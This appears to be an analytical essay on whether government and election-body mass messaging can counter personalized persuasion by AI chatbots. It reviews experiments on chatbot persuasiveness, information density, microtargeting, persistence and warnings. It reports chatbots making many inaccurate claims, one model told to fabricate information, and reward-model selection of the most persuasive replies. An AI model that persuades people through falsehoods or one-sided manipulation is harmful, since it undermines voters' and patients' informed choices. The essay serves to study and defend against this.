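# Can public authorities counter personalized AI persuasion with mass messaging?

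## The question, the argument and the units of measurement

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most current research on it concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems can hold a conversation and answer objections. Governments, election bodies and health agencies mostly rely on mass messaging, which means sending the same message to a large population. Whether such messages can offset AI appeals made to one person at a time is partly a question of psychology and partly one of arithmetic.

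Suppose a voter spends ten minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to change her mind. She gives her reasons and the chatbot answers them. When she raises a doubt, it responds with figures. Conversations were about that long in the UK experiments with paid participants reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Later that day, the voter scrolls past a 20-second advert from the election authority asking her to be careful about what she reads. The advert doesn't mention immigration, and the people who made it didn't know about her conversation.

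Real adverts look much like this. Before Australia's 2025 federal election, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC, 2025) expanded its digital and social media advertising under the slogan "Stop and Consider". A campaign flyer, the AEC's *Stop and Consider*, warns that AI-generated text, images, video and audio could deceive people about where to vote or how to complete a ballot paper, and recommends "healthy scepticism". In New Zealand, the Electoral Commission's *Take a moment before you share information* (2026) announced several months of advertising to prompt people to pause before trusting or sharing what they see.

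Both commissions keep to the voting process. The AEC does not see it as its job to judge whether political claims are true, and the New Zealand commission does not regulate the content of campaign material. So the advert might make the voter warier of the chatbot, but it will not give her the opposing arguments on immigration. A health agency can go further and argue outright that a vaccine is safe.

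### Terms that are easy to mix up

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Other sources distinguish the two slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes whether the target is fully aware of the influence, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasizes the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy.

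Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede with the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. A chatbot that offers twenty accurate facts, all on one side, is arguably even harder to classify. Most of the experiments measure how far opinion moved and do not sort the result by the means used, so "persuasion" here covers both kinds. The distinction still matters to an authority, because a campaign that teaches people to spot manipulation may do little against a well-sourced, one-sided argument.

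Personalization means using data about a person (demographics, personality, stated views) to shape the message that person gets. Microtargeting means using such data to choose which message a narrow group or individual receives. Conversational adaptation means responding to what a person says during an exchange. It needs no prior data, so a chatbot with no information about a voter can still answer the objection she has just typed. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated personalization by randomly giving some chatbots the participant's starting attitude and written reasons and withholding both from others. Another group read a fixed 200-word message with no conversation. Comparing that group with the participants who chatted shows what conversation adds, but not what adaptation alone adds, because a nine-minute chat is also longer and has room for more facts.

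Prebunking is any message that aims to make people resist misleading content and is given before they encounter it. Debunking is correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. Inoculation is a kind of prebunking that combines a warning of a coming attempt to persuade with a weakened example and its refutation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts that the psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A plain warning leaves out the example and refutation. The AEC's flyer is close to a plain warning, its online catalogue of misleading tactics is nearer to inoculation, and its register of disinformation about electoral processes is nearer to debunking.

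A point-of-use warning appears where and when a person is about to talk to an AI system. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The wording is about as generic as the AEC's, but unlike the AEC's warning, this one appeared just before the conversation.

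### The pessimistic argument

An early version of the worry appears in Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023). They started from the claim that persuasion works best when it is personal, and reasoned that a system able to persuade millions of people directly might shift mass opinion in a short time. Applied to public authorities, the argument needs five premises:

1. Conversations with AI move opinion more than generic messages do.
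2. The advantage comes from fitting the appeal to the individual, which a mass message cannot do.
3. Such conversations reach enough people to matter.
4. Generic official messages are too weak, too brief or too badly delivered to offset them.
5. Authorities have no better means.

If all five premises hold, authorities cannot counter personalized AI persuasion, but the argument can fail in several places. For example, AI conversations might move opinion more, but mainly through information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In that case, the advantage would not depend on knowing the individual, and an authority could publish many of the same kinds of facts, though it would still have to get people to read them.

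In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) questions how many people AI persuasion will reach. He accepts that AI systems persuade people in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one. If he is right, a weak official message may be adequate because there is little to offset. The conclusion also depends on the claim that authorities have no better means. An authority could run its own conversational system or regulate the persuaders, and either could defeat the conclusion even if everything said about adverts is true.

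### Points, standard deviations and percentages

In many of the experiments, people rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then subtract the average answer in a control group from the average among people who had the persuasive conversation, and report the difference in percentage points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 10 percent of people changed sides. However, "percentage points" can also refer to the share of people who support something, and a change in that share does reflect people changing sides.

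The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) included a group who had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 points on the five-point agreement scale, or about 12 points if the scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100. When the researchers counted only outright support on a single policy question as a vote in favour, the shift was 21 percentage points. Comparing that 21 with a 12 from another study could make one chatbot seem nearly twice as persuasive as the other, when the two may be equally persuasive.

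A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the result also depends on how much answers vary in each sample. The figures from Velez and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points on their five-point scale. In a more divided population, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same 0.49-point movement would be only 0.27 standard deviations.

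Percentages of an effect need the most care, because they can leave a rather different impression from the same result in points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a static message. The difference was 2.94 points, which implies roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. Orchinik and Rand report that their warnings reduced belief change by 48.1%. The average reduction was 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, against an average change of 8.42 in the groups that saw no warning. That is about a quarter, not half, because the percentage comes from dividing each warning effect by the change in its own control group before averaging, and the averages do not weight the topics alike. Both "cut by half" and "about two points" are fair descriptions of the warnings' effect.

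The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to receive a message, including those who never saw it. In the main part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot insert arguments about basic income into people's ordinary conversations over eight weeks. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations, but the topic never came up for 40% of the people assigned to that chatbot. Assignment raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who received the argument because of their assignment, provided that the assignment affected them only through the argument.

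In a typical survey experiment, the effect of being assigned a message is close to the effect of receiving it, because nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one. The two effects can differ greatly in advertising, where most of the people a campaign targets may never notice the advert. A comparison between a survey estimate for a chatbot and an intention-to-treat estimate for an advert is therefore biased against the advert, regardless of which message is better.

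### From one person to a population

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Adding the time that follows gives a simple chain:

> population effect = reach × effect on those reached × share that persists

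Reach is the share of the population exposed to a message. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect tends to depend more on reach than on persuasiveness, because widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

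Here is an invented case, with effects on a 0–100 attitude scale. Suppose that the advert argues directly against the chatbot's position.

| | Reach | Effect on those reached | Share that persists | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 1% | 10 points | 40% | 0.04 points |
| Official advert | 50% | 0.5 points | 20% | 0.05 points |

The advert has the larger effect across the population, although the conversation is twenty times as strong for each person it reaches. The 40% is realistic, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of one model's effect remained a month later. The other inputs are made up, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If the chatbot reached 2% of people, its population effect would be 0.08 points, which is larger than the advert's.

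Even where the advert outweighs the chatbot on average, it reverses almost none of the chatbot's effect on the people who talked to it. The chatbot shifted their views by 4 points, and the advert moves only those who saw it back, by 0.1 points. That may be tolerable if the concern is the total vote, but it is little use to someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a medical treatment.

A warning also has to be counted differently from a counterargument, because it weakens the effect of a conversation instead of pushing opinion the other way. It does this only for people who see it before the conversation. If it reaches half of the chatbot's users in time and halves the persuasion among them, the chatbot's population effect falls from 0.04 to 0.03 points. People who see the warning but do not then talk to the chatbot have no persuasion to resist.

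The effect on those reached should also be reduced if it was measured in a survey, because survey participants have to watch or read the message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advert's survey effect would remain if it ran as a non-skippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%.

### Recognition, attitudes and behaviour

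Studies of prebunking often test recognition by showing people posts and asking which are manipulative, or which technique a post uses. A better score may mean that people have become better at telling misleading from sound content, or just readier to call anything misleading. Studies of AI persuasion mostly measure attitudes, but authorities usually care ultimately about behaviour, such as voting or getting vaccinated.

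People who recognize an attempt to persuade them can still be persuaded. In a study by Velez and colleagues, participants who had an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than participants in a neutral chat did, yet their attitudes still moved by 0.36. This comparison cannot show whether their attitudes would have moved further had they not noticed the attempt.

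Attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour.

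A 10-point gain in spotting manipulation cannot be subtracted from a 10-point shift in attitude, because the two are measured on different scales. To find out whether a campaign protects people, researchers have to show it to one group before the persuasive conversation, give another group the conversation alone, and compare the same attitude or action in both.

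## How far a conversation with AI moves opinion, and why

The pessimistic argument begins with the premise that conversations with AI move opinion more than generic messages do. The largest test of this premise is the Levers study, three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in areas such as healthcare, transport, taxation and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction to the version in *Science* distinguishes participants from responses, so that figure may count some people more than once.

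On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. Among people who had started out disagreeing with the position, the average was 15.2 points.

### Against a written text and a campaign advert

Those averages don't settle the premise, because a written message might persuade people just as much. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word text written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the gap was 3.60 points (52%). Reading 200 words therefore had around two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction.

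The two-thirds figure is encouraging for a health agency willing to argue its case, provided people read the text. It has little bearing on a slogan such as "Stop and Consider", which makes no argument.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more realistic comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they showed some participants a 30–60 second campaign video that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition that US states charge their own residents. Others chatted with one of four recent models that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These are shares of people, so they can't be compared with the Levers figures. The video again had about two-thirds of the chatbots' effect, and it took a minute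 at most, while the median chat lasted seven turns.

On a second issue, the minimum wage, the advert moved opinion by 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots by 13.6. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took the advert's effect from an earlier study and reweighted it to fit the new sample. That earlier study had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models.

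Conversations with recent models are more persuasive than fixed messages, at least when people pay attention to both. In these comparisons, the conversation was roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as persuasive. A fixed message could easily make up that difference by reaching several times as many people.

### Candidates in three countries

People may be harder to move on a choice between two famous politicians than on college tuition for immigrants, which many have given little thought. Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion on such choices around three national elections in 2024 and 2025. In one experiment, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot that advocated for one of them. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based, and participants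 knew it would try to persuade them.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved US voters' support for Trump or Harris by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect came mainly from people who had opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted, and it was larger when the chatbot discussed policy than when it discussed personality. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that ratings in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points on average. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics found shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. The effect in the US presidential race may have been small because voters had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. If so, chatbots can move opinion most on obscure ballot questions and lesser-known candidates, where official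 information is also likely to be scarce.

Vargiu and Nai compare the US result with a realistic estimate for political advertising, a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choices. But the two figures are in different units, and a 3-point shift on a preference scale may change far fewer than 3% of votes.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Larger models were more persuasive in the Levers study. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with 1.59 extra points. But size mattered less than post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were about the same size but had different post-training. By the study's estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would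 add only 3.19 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the other person's view. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build strong persuaders outside the control of the big AI companies. That is probably right in the long run, but the reward model here was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a large one.

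Instructions also mattered. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a style of long, non-judgmental conversation. Using personal data about the participant added less than a point.

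Most of the successful methods produced conversations with high information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the randomized conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. However, the researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, and an instruction to use facts probably also changes an argument's tone and structure.

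Lin and colleagues tried a more direct test by forbidding the chatbot to use facts. This cut its persuasive power by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Chen and colleagues object that a model forbidden to use facts could argue worse in general, in which case the drop would overstate the facts' contribution.

Their own results fit poorly with the information account. They borrowed the exact information prompt from the Levers study and found no overall benefit. It made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When they rated the transcripts, heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger shifts in attitude, but calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their representative, were. The association with calls to action is weak evidence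 that they persuade, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind. But the GPT-5 result comes from random assignment, and it shows that telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

### Contests with expert persuaders

Until recently, comparisons between AI and human persuaders came out about even. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a lot between studies. Their search ended in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons were between static messages. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of what older models could do, mostly without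 a conversation.

Newer models have out-persuaded humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched people with an AI or a human persuader between October 2025 and May 2026, without telling them which. In the experiments on political attitudes, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all given the information prompt. The table gives effects in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

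| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard argued, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

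Coaching closed little of the gap. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back with longer messages and 54% more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. (The lead of 4.1 in the table uses only the AI conversations from the coaching experiment. Calculated the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0.)

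In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the most informative part of the study, the researchers made one group of AI persuaders write messages as short as a human's and wait as long as a human would before replying. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

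People were randomly assigned to the limited or the unlimited AI, so the limit must have caused the drop in persuasion. It is less clear how, because the limit made replies shorter and slower and also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims also predicted persuasion very closely.

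Still, the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, implying they made only about 4.6 per conversation. The limited AI needed 12 to be as persuasive. Either the debaters chose their claims better or something else in their messages also persuaded people.

The AI's edge over skilled humans seems to come from how much it can write in the time, rather than from any special insight into the person. The limited AI could still read and answer each objection, and its conversations lasted as many turns as before, yet it lost its whole lead. Its effect was still almost 10 points, about the same as that of the coached debaters. Both the debaters and the AI could adapt to what people said, and the experiment can't show how much of their effect came from doing so.

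If the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes, an authority can match it. The unlimited AI wrote 294 words a message and roughly 1,900 per conversation, about the length of a long leaflet, while the limited AI wrote about 350 per conversation. Publishing 1,900 words of evidence costs an authority very little, but few people would read them unprompted. The chatbot wrote in shorter messages, each replying to something the reader had just said, which may be a large part of why people kept reading.

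### Persuasion and accuracy

In the Levers study, a separate AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims made by the chatbots and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with study averages of under 6 claims and 16%.

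The evidence mostly suggests that chatbots' falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason they persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones had any additional persuasive effect.

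An authority must stick to the truth, which seems to be only a small handicap, since true claims were about as persuasive as false ones. But correcting a chatbot's false claims would leave its true ones unchallenged, and those may account for most of the persuasion. Corrections also need an audience that suspects something is wrong, and in the contests with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

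*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human persuaders more directly, by having them argue for either the true or the false answer. AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time with the true answer and 71% with the false one, while human persuaders succeeded 59% and 34% of the time. The human figures come from only 178 conversations, but the results suggest that arguing for the true answer helps human persuaders more than it helps AI.

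In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. An election body that published corrections in proportion to the errors would therefore correct claims favoring the right more often, which would be difficult for a body that depends on appearing neutral.

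### From opinions to actions

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were a demanding test of behaviour. Participants who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The rise of 19.7 percentage points came from the second experiment; the rise in the first was 12.8 points.

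The strategies that worked best for changing attitudes were not the best at getting people to act. Arguing from information about the issue was among the strongest strategies for changing people's views of a petition, but it was the weakest of eight at getting them to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the techniques raised the effect to 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

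Effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on signing, but all eight strategies worked fairly well on signing, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. Still, the result means that the case for information density applies only to changing opinions. A public body that wants to stop people from acting on a chatbot's advice can't assume that a dense page of facts is the right approach.

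Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well an AI and 18 canvassers from a UK firm could persuade people to donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. In this experiment the AI did rely on facts, mainly about what a donation achieves. The canvassers had to work in text, without the face-to-face contact their job often involves, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a monthly direct debit or out of a vaccination.

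Neither set of experiments included a leaflet or an advert. The petition researchers compared their own effects with those from other trials of canvassing and direct messages, and judged them comparable and often larger, but those other trials differed a lot. The evidence that conversation works better than a mass message is therefore stronger for attitudes than for behaviour.

### How quickly the effects fade

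Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after a month, slightly less than the 36–42% in the Levers study. The longest follow-up was in the contests with expert persuaders, where the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new donation decision.

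An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But because the effect declines, timing matters. In the calculation that multiplies reach, effect and persistence, a persistence of 40% suits a conversation held a month before polling day, and 14% is closer for one held the previous winter. A campaign that understood this would save its conversations for the last few weeks, when an election body has the least time to respond.

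### What paid, attentive participants can show

These experiments assign people to conditions at random, so they give good evidence of how a conversation affects the kind of person who agrees to have one. Participants in the Levers study stayed for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two and still collected their fee, so they were not staying just for the money.

The experiments can't show how many people would start such a conversation unpaid, or what would happen once they also faced rival messages and distractions. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, also points out that Lin and colleagues' participants were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and that nobody measured how they voted.

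Paying survey participants inflates the measured effects of both chatbots and mass messages, but probably not equally. Even outside a survey, someone typing replies to a chatbot is giving it at least some attention, so moving from paid surveys to everyday life probably weakens a chatbot's effect per person reached less than an advert's.

Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist commenting on the same page, thinks the survey results are more likely to be too low than too high, because people encounter AI repeatedly in everyday life and may trust it more when it is built into tools they already use. Repeated exposure could add up, but covert persuasion had little effect in the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which came closer to those conditions.

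## How much personal data adds

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that AI's advantage comes from tailoring the appeal to the individual. Most experiments have tested the effect of personal data rather than conversational adaptation, because researchers can easily give a profile to one chatbot and withhold it from another. Personal data also worried people after the 2016 US election, when they learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters.

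### When tailoring can work

Personal data improves a message only if it changes what the persuader should say. Suppose a health agency has two adverts for a vaccine, one about protecting yourself and one about protecting your family. Half of its audience is under 50. Here are two invented cases, with effects in points on a 0–100 attitude scale.

| | "Protect yourself" | "Protect your family" | Best advert for each group |
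|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: under 50 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Case A: 50 and over | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Case A: everyone | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Case B: under 50 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Case B: 50 and over | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Case B: everyone | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The gain from targeting is the average effect when each group sees its best advert, minus the average effect when everyone sees the best single advert. In case A, the gain is 6 − 4 = 2 points. In case B, the family advert works best for both groups, so the gain is 4.5 − 4.5 = 0. The older group in case B is much easier to persuade, which might help the agency decide whom to reach, but it doesn't change which advert works best for them.

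The benefit of targeting also depends on how accurately the agency can use its data to assign people to groups. In case A, if it assigns a quarter of people to the wrong group, the average effect falls from 6 points to 5. If it assigns half of them to the wrong group, the effect falls to 4 points, the same as with no data.

Most political messages seem to be closer to case B. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research in which messages had broadly similar effects on people whatever their demographic traits.

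### Choosing between finished adverts

Before AI could write a new message for each person, campaigns targeted people by choosing between adverts they already had. Tappin and colleagues (2023) measured how much this helped in experiments described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested video adverts for two policies, a US immigration bill and universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which adverts worked on whom, then used it to pick adverts for some of about 5,000 other participants. The rest saw the advert that had done best overall, an advert picked at random, or basic information about the policy.

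Targeting on one trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advert. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. The gain varied a lot between the two policies. *Political micro-targeting*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that targeting more than doubled the effect for the immigration policy.

A gain of 70% is substantial, so case A does occur. But the model learned from 23,000 people's responses. David Rand, one of the researchers, notes that political campaigns rarely get such good feedback, whereas a company selling products can see who bought them. And if one trait is enough, messages don't need to be tailored to individuals. A health agency could make two versions of an advert, each for millions of people, and get most of the benefit.

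The size of the gain depends heavily on what the targeted adverts are compared with. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) found that targeting anti-Biden adverts moved voters without a party allegiance by 7 to 9 percentage points, but the comparison group saw adverts picked at random. In case B, random adverts would have an average effect of 3.5 points and targeted ones 4.5. The extra point would come entirely from dropping the weaker advert, which a campaign can do without knowing anything about its audience.

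Choosing a better advert may well help more than personalizing one. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyzes published data and finds that adverts differ in persuasiveness by far more than personalization adds. He also argues that campaign staff are bad at guessing which adverts will work on people unlike themselves. An authority with a limited budget should probably pay to test several messages before it buys any data.

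The one-trait limit has exceptions. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) estimates how well different messages would steer shoppers towards efficient light bulbs. More data helped, though the gains were small. Targeting on 20 traits lowered average energy intensity from 1.88 under the best uniform message to 1.84, while targeting on 10 traits lowered it from 1.87 to 1.86.

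### Messages written for one person

AI removed the need for a stock of finished adverts, and early results seemed to favor tailoring. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's personality, political ideology or moral values. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants found the matched messages more persuasive, and the messages had more influence on what they were willing to pay or donate. In one experiment, people compared an iPhone advert written for an extravert with one written for a reserved person. The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the advert written for an extravert.

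In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky report that people also rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. They call the effects "rather small", but estimate that matching would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the adverts, counting people as persuaded if their rating passed the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. An effect of that size could swing a close election if it carried over to votes, but rating an advert as persuasive doesn't mean changing your mind. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for matched adverts in three further experiments, again in ratings.

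Comparing a matched message with a mismatched one is also a weak test, because an advert written for introverts is easy to outperform when the reader is an extravert. An authority needs to know whether the matched message is more persuasive than a good message written for everyone.

Hackenburg and Margetts made both comparisons in an experiment with 8,587 people on four US political issues. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a 200-word message for each participant. For one group, it used between one and nine facts from each person's demographic and political profile. For a second, it used a false profile, and for a third, it wrote the most persuasive message it could without a profile. The researchers then measured support for the policy. The table gives effects in percentage points relative to a control group.

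| Issue | True profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Messages written without a profile did best on average, although their lead over messages written with a true profile could be due to chance. On China and NATO, a true profile clearly made the messages worse. Comparing only true and false profiles would have shown a 1.7-point advantage for true profiles, which might have been mistaken for a benefit of using personal data.

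Each additional fact about the person changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tailoring worked better on people aged 46 and over than on younger people.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, as in case B. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to write for stereotypes, for example as if all Democrats held the same opinion. Better models could remove the last two causes but not the first. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result describes what models could do in 2023 and 2024 and doesn't set an upper limit on how effective tailoring can be.

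### Profiles in debates and conversations

The best-known result in favour of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short debates with either a human or GPT-4, and some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's sociodemographic details. The researchers then measured how far participants agreed with their opponent's position. GPT-4 with personal details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing agreement than human opponents did (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7%).

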